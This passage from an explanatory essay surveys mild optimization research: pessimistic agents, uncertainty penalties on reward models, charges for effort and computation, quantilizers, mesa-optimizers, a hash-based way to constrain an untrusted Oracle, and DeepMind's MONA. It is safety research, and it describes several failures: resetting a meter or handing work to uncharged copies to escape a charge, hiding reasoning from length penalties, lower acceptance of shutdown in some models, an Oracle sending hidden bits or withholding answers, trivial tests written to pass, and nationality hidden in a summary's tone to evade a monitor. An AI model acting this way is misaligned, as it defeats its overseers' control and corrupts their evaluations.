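Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally, that pessimism could discourage an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose an operator types the rewards on a keyboard, and the agent can't tell whether its goal is the typed number or the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities would value the takeover by how much it would satisfy the operator, which is presumably very little.

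### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Language models can use a cheaper form of pessimism. Developers train several reward models and lower an answer's score when they disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing rules for doing this are special cases or approximations of one formula. If the uncertainty about an answer's reward follows a bell curve, the formula becomes

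pessimistic score = average score − variance / (2β),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty in training, though designers could also set the degree of pessimism separately. A very large β gives the plain average. As β approaches zero, the full formula, though not this bell-curve version, gives the lowest score from any of the models.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it 0. The average is 0.8. With β at 0.1, the full formula lowers this to about 0.16, so an answer that all ten models score at 0.5 would rank higher. The bell-curve version gives about −0.09, which is too pessimistic because it is lower than any of the ten scores.

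The adjustment depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. With five reward models, Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the estimated variance at about 71%. Reward models trained in similar ways can also share a mistake, and if they all give an answer the same wrong score, it gets no penalty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ways of estimating this uncertainty and found that the best one depended on the case, but it didn't test them in reinforcement learning.

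The method Yu, Wu and Block (2026) describe in *From Curiosity to Caution* needs only one reward model. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. Its predictions are worse for answers unlike those it trained on, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score. They tested this with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The small network had trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the test questions included harder mathematics from MATH-500 and other kinds of reasoning from BIG-Bench Hard.

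Each cell in the table shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

| Test | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | **82.6, then 81.1** |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | **13.6, then 11.9** | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | **22.9, then 22.1** | 18.5, then 11.0 |

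The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard. On the two tests unlike the small network's training data, completely ignoring the reward model worked best. The combined method did worse there because the reward model was misleading, so these results reflect the reward model's poor quality more than how well the two signals work together.

Some of the benefit comes from a superficial kind of familiarity, the format of the answer. The GSM8K instructions ask for the final number in a particular format. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that most answers to the easier problems are correct but that some ignore the format, so filtering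 on format alone helps.

The method also provably beats plain best-of-n in a simplified setting where the reward model is exactly right about familiar features and wrong only about unfamiliar ones. The penalty would help little if the reward model overrated ordinary-looking answers.

### Exploiting the measure of strangeness

Choosing the best of 512 answers applies only nine bits of selection. A much stronger search could select for unfamiliar answers that get too high a score from the reward model and too small a penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a similar penalty during reinforcement learning, where the pressure to find such answers is greater.

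Yu and colleagues also tested larger versions of the small network. These predicted the reward model's features with about half the error, but accuracy at n = 512 was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the lighter versions. They think the larger networks had also become good at predicting the features of unfamiliar answers, so those answers no longer stood out.

Searching for the most typical option can also backfire. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, an early post on the burrito problem, Taylor measures how unnatural a way of making burritos is by how much it raises the probability of any particular burrito. The measure applies to the whole process because judging single burritos by their probability goes wrong. The atoms in a warm, ordinary burrito can be arranged in a vast number of ways, each extremely improbable, so the most probable single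 burritos would be small, cold and crystalline, according to the discussion of the post.

In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Armstrong (2017) tried to defeat Taylor's measure with burritos full of nanomachines that filter out some of the carbon-12. Taylor replied that the nanomachines themselves would make the burritos very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that the natural distribution includes some burritos with metal in them.

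A limit on effort therefore usefully complements conservatism. Conservatism can rule out strange plans that a short search might find, and a milder search is less likely to find plans that exploit flaws in the definition of "strange".

### Ruling out what is new

A conservative agent may reject good solutions because they are unfamiliar. Every new method of making burritos produces some that the old methods would hardly ever have produced, so Taylor warns in her post that a strict system could end up paralyzed. Cohen and Hutter's theorem also applies to good and bad events alike. The first dose of a new medicine is unprecedented, so an agent pessimistic enough for the theorem to apply would leave that dose to its mentor.

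Cohen and Hutter still expect a pessimistic agent to outperform people, because people often overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, and a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit them. But in the numerical example above, 99% pessimism is far too little for the safety theorem to guarantee anything. An agent pessimistic enough for the guarantee to apply could rely only on much more certain patterns, and people have presumably missed fewer of those. Cohen and colleagues similarly expect their pessimistic reference policy to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible performance.

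The agent can ask a person to approve any unfamiliar step. This works for a new paint that someone can try on a spare panel. It works less well for a plan unlike anything the person has seen, and people also find such cases the hardest to label correctly.

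## Can an agent be charged for effort, computation or resources?

People usually stop improving a job when further work isn't worth the trouble. Designers could give an agent the same reason to stop by having it maximize

task score − λ × effort,

where λ is the price of one unit of effort. At a price of zero, the agent is an ordinary maximizer, and at a high enough price it does nothing. Unlike a conservative agent, it needs no measure of which plans are strange. The car painter's score never exceeds 1, so if each hour of work costs 0.01, no plan that takes more than 100 hours can beat doing nothing.

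The formula doesn't specify what counts as effort, and every obvious candidate makes some drastic plan cheap.

| Effort measured by | A drastic plan that costs little |
|---|---|
| Time | Run a million machines for one minute |
| Energy | Take over machines that other people are already running |
| Money | Steal everything the job requires |
| Computing steps | Release self-copying paint, because it is the first idea that comes up |
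| Bits of optimization | Do something drastic that people in the same position often do |

### Charging for time

One proposal has the agent choose a plan and a finishing time T to maximize U(T) − λT, where U(T) is a bounded score for the state of the world at time T and λ is a penalty per hour. Suppose each hour of work halves the remaining doubt about whether the car is pink, so the chance of success after T hours is 1 − 0.5^T. If λ is 0.05, the fourth hour adds 0.0625, which is more than the penalty, but the fifth adds only 0.031, so the agent stops after four hours. If λ is 0.001, it works for nine hours.

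Because the agent chooses T, the designers don't have to guess when further work will stop being worthwhile. Time is also a single number that can be measured without any knowledge of human values. It keeps passing while helpers work, so the agent doesn't avoid the charge by delegating.

But the agent still looks for the best possible combination of plan and finishing time, and nothing limits how hard it optimizes within its four hours. Nothing that happens after T affects its score, so it isn't charged for any helper it leaves running. If it can't be certain that T has passed, it will keep acting on the small chance that it hasn't, because its actions can affect its score only in that case. One suggested fix is to reward the agent if a person who sees the state of the world judges that the agent and all its copies and successors are off at time T. This relies on human judgment, which a charge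 on time was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Charging for search

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) considers penalizing an agent for thinking. An embedded agent is one whose thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, such as a program running on a chip, so the agent's objective can refer to that process.

Kinniment's example is a machine that sells tickets at a price c, each printed with a random number between 0 and 1. A player can buy as many as she likes but cashes in only the best one. If her best ticket so far is worth x, the next one beats it with probability 1 − x, and when it does, it is better by (1 − x)/2 on average. The expected gain from buying another ticket is therefore (1 − x)²/2. She should stop once this is less than c, which happens when x is above 1 − √(2c).

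| Price of a ticket | She stops at a ticket above | Tickets bought on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 |

If the tickets stand for plans and their numbers for expected scores, an agent that maximizes its score minus its search costs will behave like a satisficer, and the cost of searching will determine its threshold.

How safe that is depends on where the plans come from. If the agent draws them at random from what a human painter would do, a charge of 0.02 makes it pick at random from the best 20% of human plans. A 0.2-quantilizer does the same, so the same cap on hidden harm applies. But the cap holds because the draws are random, and the charge only sets its size. An agent that can reason backward from its goal to an extreme plan may need very little search to find one. A charge on search also doesn't make the final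 choice milder because, as *Mild optimization* points out, taking the top plan from a ranked list is just as easy as taking a random one near the top.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a general price for making a decision. Their agent starts with habits, a distribution p₀ over what it would do without thinking, and deciding changes this to a new distribution p. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the remaining ones were, that costs add up over successive steps, and that reaching a less probable set costs more. The cost must then be proportional to the logarithm of the probability, so narrowing the possibilities to a quarter costs twice as much as narrowing them to a half. They compare this to squeezing a gas molecule into part of a box, where the work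 required follows the same rule. The agent maximizes

Σ p(x) × U(x) − (1/β) × Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / p₀(x)).

This is the KL-penalized objective used to train language models, with 1/β as the weight of the penalty. Here too, a single plan whose value is hugely overestimated can outweigh the penalty. If β is zero, the agent follows its habits, and as β grows without limit, it becomes a maximizer.

Ortega and Braun show that β behaves like the number of options the agent samples. In their example, someone draws balls numbered 1 to 10 from an urn, returning each one and recording the highest number so far. High numbers are rare, and each extra draw helps less than the one before. If each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, the best time to stop is after about 35 draws.

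The formula penalizes an agent for how far its behavior moves from habit, which may have little to do with how much computing it did. An agent that runs a data center for a week and then does what it would have done anyway incurs no penalty. Ortega and Braun leave the connection to computing time and memory for future work.

They also discuss an infinite regress. An agent that works out how much thinking is worthwhile has to solve a harder problem than the one it started with, and thinking about that problem uses resources too. Their solution is an agent that can't reason about its own limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and only an outside observer can see the tradeoff. But such an agent stops because it has run out of resources, not because it is penalized for using them, so it stays mild only while it can't get more. Taylor and colleagues rejected that kind of weakness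 as a safeguard in their 2016 agenda.

### Measuring optimization directly

Designers could avoid these substitutes if they could measure optimization and penalize it directly. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of no one who had tried, though they mentioned two existing measures of something similar.

The universal intelligence measure of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter adds up how well an agent would do in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. It measures general ability and gives almost no information about how hard the agent is trying at its current task. An agent told to paint a car could lower its score by becoming incompetent at chess while still painting as obsessively as before.

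The other is empowerment, the amount of information an agent's actions can carry to its own later observations. An agent that can reliably bring about any of 1,024 distinguishable futures has 10 bits of empowerment. Penalizing empowerment would discourage an agent from collecting tools and influence. But empowerment measures what the agent could do, so a painter standing idle in a well-stocked garage may score higher than one with a single brush who keeps refining a paint job long after it is good enough.

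Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as any rule that takes a power level k, a target value function and a starting distribution over states of the world, and returns a new distribution. The rule must meet four conditions:

1. At k = 0, the distribution stays the same.
2. The average target value never falls as k rises.
3. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states close to the highest target value.
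4. The average target value approaches that highest value.

The third and fourth conditions are equivalent if the target is bounded. If it has no upper limit, a rule could meet the fourth but not the third by leaving the world almost certainly worthless, with a tiny chance of something ever more valuable.

In their railway example, the agent wrongly gives a crash the top value of 1.0, while the three safe states are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. One optimizer that meets the definition multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × value) and rescales, which is Ortega and Braun's formula again. If all four states start equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1 and 70% at k = 10. Another optimizer that meets the definition always picks the highest-valued state when k is above zero, so it crashes the trains every time, even at k = 0.001.

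So k can mean different things for different optimizers, and a designer couldn't penalize an agent for it without first choosing a particular rule. The definition also doesn't include time, energy or computation. It is enough for Cross and colleagues' theorems, which concern the limit of unlimited power, but mild optimization concerns the levels of power below that limit.

### How an agent avoids the charge

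Suppose the designers settle for penalizing the car painter for its own computing. A meter counts the units of computation, and the agent subtracts a penalty for them from its chance of success.

| Plan | Units charged | Chance of a pink car | Score at 0.001 a unit | Score at 0.005 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how to brush the car | 100 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Build a stronger AI to do the job | 60 | 0.99999 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
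| Brush the car and reset the meter | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pass the job to an uncharged copy | 5 | 0.9999 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Release self-copying paint | 2 | 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The plan the designers want comes last at both prices, and raising the price only makes the gap wider.

The copy runs the same program without the charge, so the charge does not limit how hard it optimizes. A commenter on Kinniment's post raised this objection, noting that the agent's objective favors efficiency only in its *own* thinking. Kinniment suggests that a charge on thinking may be reflectively stable, because the agent is still an ordinary maximizer and has no unusual decision rule to abandon. That holds only if the charge also covers its successors' thinking.

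If the agent can reset the meter, it can raise its score by lowering the penalty. If the meter can show a negative number, the score has no upper limit, and the agent can gain more from changing the reading than from the car.

The charge also discourages the thinking that would reveal that the self-copying paint is dangerous. If checking the paint's side effects takes 20 units, the check lowers the agent's score by 0.02 without making a pink car more likely.

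In *Mild optimization*, a clever but lazy person plans to build a stronger AI. This plan works even if no uncharged system exists yet, and it becomes more attractive as the task gets harder. It saves the painter only 40 units. But an agent that would need ten million units to cure a disease by itself, and ten thousand to build an AI that could cure it, would save nearly all of those ten million units by building the AI.

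### Charging for what happens downstream

The natural reply is to charge the agent for all the computing that wouldn't have happened without it. If the copy uses a million units, the agent scores about −999 at the lower rate for passing the job to it.

Kinniment points out that it is hard to make an agent responsible for its delegates' thinking without also making it responsible for all future human thinking. For example, a pink car gets its owner and the neighbors talking. If the agent is charged for the thinking this involves, it can improve its score by hiding the car, much as a low-impact agent that builds a house might keep the owner out of it. If the agent also gets credit for thinking it prevents, switching off other people's computers will improve its score even more. Leaving human thinking out of the charge gives the agent a reason to talk people into doing the hard optimization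 for it.

Even a charge on downstream computation would miss the self-copying paint, which does its damage by chemistry. Another commenter suggested charging for negentropy, roughly the capacity for useful work, which every physical process uses up. That would cover paint as well as computers, but a charge on everything the agent sets in motion is close to an impact measure and has the same difficulties in handling intended effects.

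A broad penalty on computing also applies to carrying out plans, not just choosing them. Kinniment expects a general penalty to favor simple plans, whether or not they are good, and thinks it would be hard to set one that makes the agent mild without distorting its choice of plan. One benefit is that an agent that has nearly finished might switch itself off to save computing, but an agent with a hard task might do the same as soon as it detects how hard the task is.

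Kinniment suggests that the charge might partly protect against these loopholes by limiting the agent's search. With a charge of 0.02 per ticket, the player in the ticket example looks at only five tickets on average. If one plan in 1,000 is a high-scoring way around the charge, an agent that searches this little will adopt such a plan only 0.5% of the time, while a search without the charge would almost certainly find one. Even a badly written penalty could therefore work for a while.

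A charge for effort probably wouldn't hold for long. If the agent has a 0.5% risk of escaping the charge on each task, it has a 99% chance of escaping at least once over 1,000 tasks, and once it escapes it is no longer mild. Partial escapes make this worse, because a lower charge on computation leads the agent to search more, which makes the next escape more likely. Kinniment warns that this feedback could cause a sharp and unexpected switch from satisficing to maximizing.

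### Length penalties and effort settings

Developers already limit the effort of language models in similar ways. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can penalize long reasoning during training, cap the number of tokens, or let users choose an effort level.

Modest limits don't necessarily reduce accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a training penalty for overthinking in models that answer questions about sound. The best accuracy was 77.1% with the penalty, using 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, and 76.5% without it. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) is closer to the formula at the start of this section, because its game-playing agents receive feedback on how much computation they use and can choose to use less. They did better than ordinary agents on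 75% of games while using about a third as much computation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at "high" effort rather than "max".

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. In another task, models predicted students' grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best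 predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

That failure resembles the extremal Goodhart effect because more search leads the model from a sensible rule of thumb to a clever but wrong theory. But Gema and colleagues chose tasks likely to show a decline, and they found no decline on standard arithmetic tests. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra reasoning helps when it produces varied, relevant attempts that can be judged reliably, but that otherwise it may only amplify mistakes.

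A tight cap limits what an agent can do on long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators raise the limit on computing. Choosing the limit is also difficult. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026), a study of coding agents found that their tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary coding questions and that the amount was extremely hard to predict. A cap set too high wouldn't restrain an agent, and one set too low could stop it halfway through a change to someone's software.

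### Has less thinking meant safer conduct?

Longer reasoning hasn't consistently made models less willing to be shut down. Gema and colleagues gave models safety questions, such as whether a model is okay with its developers unplugging it in favor of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For OpenAI's o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71% or 72%. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. These results are weak evidence about what a model would do to avoid a shutdown, because they are answers to multiple-choice questions and Claude's reasoning often included doubts about whether its preference was real or simulated.

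Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Lie* that models were more likely to choose an honest option over a deceptive one when they reasoned first, and that longer reasoning generally increased the effect. In the scenarios they tested, being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise of up to $100,000. Models that had to answer immediately favored honesty about 80% of the time.

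The arguments in the models' reasoning don't seem to be what made them honest. When Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from the reasoning and asked another model to guess it, the guesses were about 97% accurate for honest decisions but only 53% accurate for deceptive ones, little better than chance. Rewording the question also reversed deceptive answers much more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues think that deception is an unstable state for these models, and that almost any kind of reasoning tends to return them to their honest default.

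On that account, the effect of more thinking would depend on the default that training produced. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) supports this. Longer reasoning could increase the internal activity associated with exploiting the reward in models trained on a flawed reward, but not in models with benign training.

More thinking can also make harmful behavior more careful. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played the impostor in a deception game and had to kill its crewmates without giving itself away. With high reasoning effort, it kept putting off attacks until there were no witnesses, and its win rate fell from 58% to 21%. This was an exploratory test of one model over 24 matches. The impostor did less harm within the game's time limit, but waiting until nobody is watching would be worrying in a system with no time limit.

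Penalizing computation during training might matter more than limiting it afterward, because it could affect which kind of model training produces. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument that schemers need extra reasoning that other models don't, such as checking whether it is time to escape. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that a well-tuned preference for fast programs could largely prevent one route to deception. But the fastest program for some complex tasks may be one that learns as it runs, and what it learns could be deceptive.

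The usual penalty on language models, a length penalty, also covers only part of their thinking. It counts the tokens a model writes, so a model can reduce the penalty by doing more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything, where people can't read it.

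## Can an agent's own thinking be made mild?

An agent can have a limited goal and a mild rule for choosing among plans and still optimize hard in another part of its thinking. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom. If the broom maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full, it keeps adding water, just as the car painter keeps adding coats.

A broom that accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron has no reason to keep adding water. But besides choosing a plan, it has to store what it learns, predict how water behaves and find a route to the well. If the process that manages its memory tries to improve efficiency as far as possible, that process has no stopping point, and it might go on rewriting the rest of the program or looking for more hardware long after the cauldron is full.

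### Where a planner could maximize

A simple planner proposes plans, predicts what each would do, ranks them, refines the promising ones and picks one. For the car painter, each of these steps has a mild version and a maximizing version.

| Step | Mild version | Maximizing version | What could go wrong if it maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Draw 100 plans from what a human painter might do | Search for the plans likely to score highest | Every plan on the list is extreme |
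| Predict | Stop when the forecast is good enough to compare plans | Make the forecast as accurate as possible | The agent takes over computers and cameras to improve it |
| Rank | Treat nearly equal scores as ties | Separate the plans by the twentieth decimal place | Tiny errors in the scores decide the order |
| Refine | Fix obvious faults | Keep changing the plan until nothing raises its score | An ordinary plan turns into an extreme one |
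| Pick | Choose at random from the ten best | Take the top plan | Any plan with an inflated score wins |

Quantilizing makes the last step mild, but a maximizing step earlier can do far more damage than a mild one. Suppose an agent starts with 100 human plans, refines them, and then quantilizes over the results, and that one human plan in a million is a disaster that gets a very high score. A mild refining step leaves the plans roughly as they are, so the chance that they include a disaster stays at about 1 in 10,000. A maximizing step tries 10,000 variations of each plan and keeps the one with the highest score. If one variation in a million is a disaster, the chance that at least one disaster reaches the last step rises to about 63%.

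| Refining step | Picking step | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Mild | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mild | Maximizing | 1 in 10,000 |
| Maximizing | Mild | 1 in 10 |
| Maximizing | Maximizing | 63% |

A mild pick lowers the risk by a factor of ten at most, while a mild refining step lowers it by a factor of thousands. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds in the third row, but only relative to the plans that the last step draws from, which after refining are no longer plans a human would be likely to choose.

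### Moving the maximization somewhere else

Some steps in an agent's thinking can maximize safely. *Thinking about maximization and corrigibility* (Payor, 2023) describes several situations where this usually works. The measure may be tightly connected to what people want, as in proving theorems or compressing data. The options may form a closed set, such as the legal moves in chess. People may know that the search is too limited to find ways to break the measure, or they may keep improving the measure to withstand the search. By these standards, the car painter could safely search a map for the shortest route to the paint shop, but it could not safely search for the best possible version of its whole plan.

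Payor mainly criticizes designs that move the maximization into another part of the system without removing it. Suppose an agent picks at random from the top 1% of reasonable human plans. Its job is to build a monitor that flags computer code for training large language models, so it needs a component that understands code very well. One reasonable human plan is to train this component by machine learning, which may involve open-ended maximization even though the agent chose the plan mildly.

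An AI that maximizes a goal it is still learning from its operators has a similar problem. It learns something about the goal when they try to switch it off, but it may still calculate that it would do better by staying on, for instance because it could then learn more.

Payor tentatively suggests an AI that wants its processes to run only while its operators have a good model of them and are choosing to run them on that basis. If the operators tried to switch it off, the AI would take that as evidence that this was no longer so, and stop. Payor calls the idea "far from a coherent vision", since nobody knows how to make an AI want this. One commenter was alarmed that such an AI seems to need to reason about the alignment of its own parts, which requires the kind of thinking people would most like to keep out of it.

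### Optimizers that nobody designed

A search can also produce an unintended optimizer. MIRI's researchers called such optimizers daemons, but they are now usually called "mesa-optimizers", from a Greek word used as the opposite of "meta". Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself does optimization. Its mesa-objective is the goal it actually pursues. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what people want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the training objective.

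Training searches through many possible programs for one that scores well. A program that compares options and picks the best can score well on many tasks, so training may arrive at one even though nobody wrote it. The objective that program pursues, called its mesa-objective, may also differ from the training objective in ways that training doesn't reveal. A car-painting AI whose objective is for the camera to register pink behaves just like one whose objective is a pink car, until it gets a chance to tamper with the camera.

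Making the outer search mild doesn't prevent it from producing a maximizer, because a score threshold doesn't restrict how a network does the task. Suppose 1,000 possible networks score at least 0.95 at planning paint jobs, and 300 of them do it by maximizing some goal of their own. A training process that picks one of the 1,000 at random will produce a maximizer 30% of the time. How often real training produces such networks is an empirical question.

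### Quantilizing at every level

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, which designers may have to learn from data. Learning that distribution is another search, which can also produce inflated scores and mesa-optimizers. In 2018 Demski proposed quantilizing that search as well, but the second quantilizer also needs a base distribution, and so does each one added after it.

Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* describes a later version built around programs that answer questions. Users can ask such a program for help with a task, for a safe distribution of programs, or for a way to score programs.

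1. People supply an initial distribution of programs and an initial scoring rule.
2. The system quantilizes, which produces a new distribution made up of the better programs.
3. It draws two programs from this distribution independently. One supplies the next distribution, the other supplies the next scoring rule, and the system quantilizes again.
4. It repeats the third step until another round adds nothing.

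No program evaluates itself. People can also give feedback on how a program thinks, by labeling pieces of source code and individual reasoning steps as acceptable or bad. If they label an open-ended search as a bad step, later rounds should learn to reject programs that contain one, even in a form nobody has labeled. In principle, such feedback covers every part of the process that can adapt, including the memory manager and the final choice.

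Demski himself raised the most serious objections. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make a catastrophe up to ten times as likely. If every round starts with the risk left by the round before, a one-in-a-million risk could grow to 1 in 10 after five rounds, and after six there is no guarantee. Later rounds might get better at recognizing catastrophes, and if each round added half as much risk as the one before, the total would stay below twice the first round's risk. But Demski didn't see how to show that the programs would improve fast enough.

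Random choice can also compound errors in this design. If the system draws a poor scoring rule, it will select poor programs, which will supply the distributions and scoring rules for later rounds. Another problem is that many programs may have values that are coherent but wrong. Suppose 1 program in 1,000 is what the designers want and 10 in 1,000 would be catastrophic. To find the good ones reliably, q has to be about 0.001. The quantilizer's upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is then 0.01/0.001, or 10, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

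Drawing only programs similar to the current one would help, because the designers would then need to assume only that catastrophic *changes* are rare. But a program that differs from its predecessor in a single answer could still lead a later round to reverse the scoring rule.

A commenter on the post asked why a system should handle feedback at very high levels, where people would be judging ways of judging ways of judging programs, if people can't give such feedback. Demski replied that the system should generalize what it learns at lower levels, such as how to recognize manipulation, to higher ones. The commenter preferred a more modest design, in which an AI falls back on a safe default policy in any situation not on an approved list, which people extend over time. By then, Demski had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

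### Making thought part of the goal

In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment considers penalizing an agent for its own thinking. In principle, the penalty could cover every subprocess, including a mesa-optimizer, because they all run on the agent's hardware. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational choice treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment and acting on it from outside, so these models cannot represent such a penalty.

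Kinniment is most confident of a weaker claim, that such agents might behave in ways that have no equivalent in agents separate from their world. But even if the agent couldn't avoid the penalty on computing by handing its thinking to another system, the penalty would bring back the problem with the broom's memory. An agent that maximizes its score minus this penalty has a reason to make the penalty as small as it can, including by making its use of memory as efficient as possible.

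### Getting a mild answer from a maximizer

Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, assumes that people already have a maximizer, a powerful system called the Oracle that finds outputs with excellent scores. They can't trust it, because it may choose outputs that also serve a hidden goal of its own. Fischer proposes leaving it too little choice among outputs to pursue that goal.

Suppose the users want a recipe for pink paint, and a trillion possible recipes are good enough. A thousand of these are dangerous because they would serve the Oracle's hidden goal. The users pick a random rule that accepts one recipe in 100 million, and ask for a good-enough recipe that passes the rule. About 10,000 good-enough recipes will pass. The chance that any dangerous recipe passes is at most 1,000 in 100 million, or 1 in 100,000.

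In general, let S be the number of good-enough outputs, D the number of dangerous ones among them, and suppose the rule accepts one output in m. Then

chance that any dangerous output passes ≤ D/m,

chance that no good-enough output passes ≤ m/S.

The method works if m is much larger than D and much smaller than S. The rule can use a randomly chosen hash function that maps each output to a number from 1 to m, and accept only the outputs that map to a particular number. Users can easily check whether an answer passes. If m is close to S, only about one good-enough output passes, so the Oracle has almost nothing to choose between. The result is close to a random draw from all the good-enough outputs, which is what a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution would give. The method therefore makes a maximizer behave like a quantilizer without changing how the maximizer thinks.

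The guarantee depends on dangerous outputs being rare. Fischer argues that they are, since an output is dangerous only if something selected it for a harmful purpose. The writer Gwern disagreed in the replies, because plans can also be dangerous through what they leave out. A plan to cure cancer might include setting up a database but omit changing its default password. Hackers would then steal the Oracle's code, though the Oracle had done nothing to cause this. Most plans for a complicated project may have some flaw of this kind, and choosing among them at random doesn't remove a flaw that most of them share. Fischer replied that ordinary security mistakes are much easier to guard against than a superintelligent adversary, and that the method should be used only for goals that most good-enough plans achieve safely.

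Other commenters looked for ways the Oracle could still exert influence. It can choose whether to answer, which lets it send one bit per question, or a kilobyte over 8,000 questions. It could also pretend to find no answer until the users loosen the rule enough to let a dangerous one through. Fischer acknowledges that danger and suggests comparing several Oracles and scrapping any caught withholding answers. That fails if all sufficiently capable Oracles adopt the same deception. The users must also estimate S and D well enough to choose m, and they need a reliable way to check that an answer is good enough.

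### Limiting how far ahead the optimization looks

Another approach leaves the strength of the optimization alone but shortens its reach. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors actions that lead to high rewards later, so a model can learn to set up an exploit at one step and profit from it at another. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested a way to remove that incentive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods train an agent to maximize different things at each step:

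- ordinary reinforcement learning: this step's reward + expected later rewards
- MONA: this step's reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another AI system, predicts how useful the action will be later, without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence states or rewards after the current step, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

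The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent did better on tests that neither had seen.

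In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. The agent earned 1 point for making the rewarded decision and lost 1 for making the other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its results.

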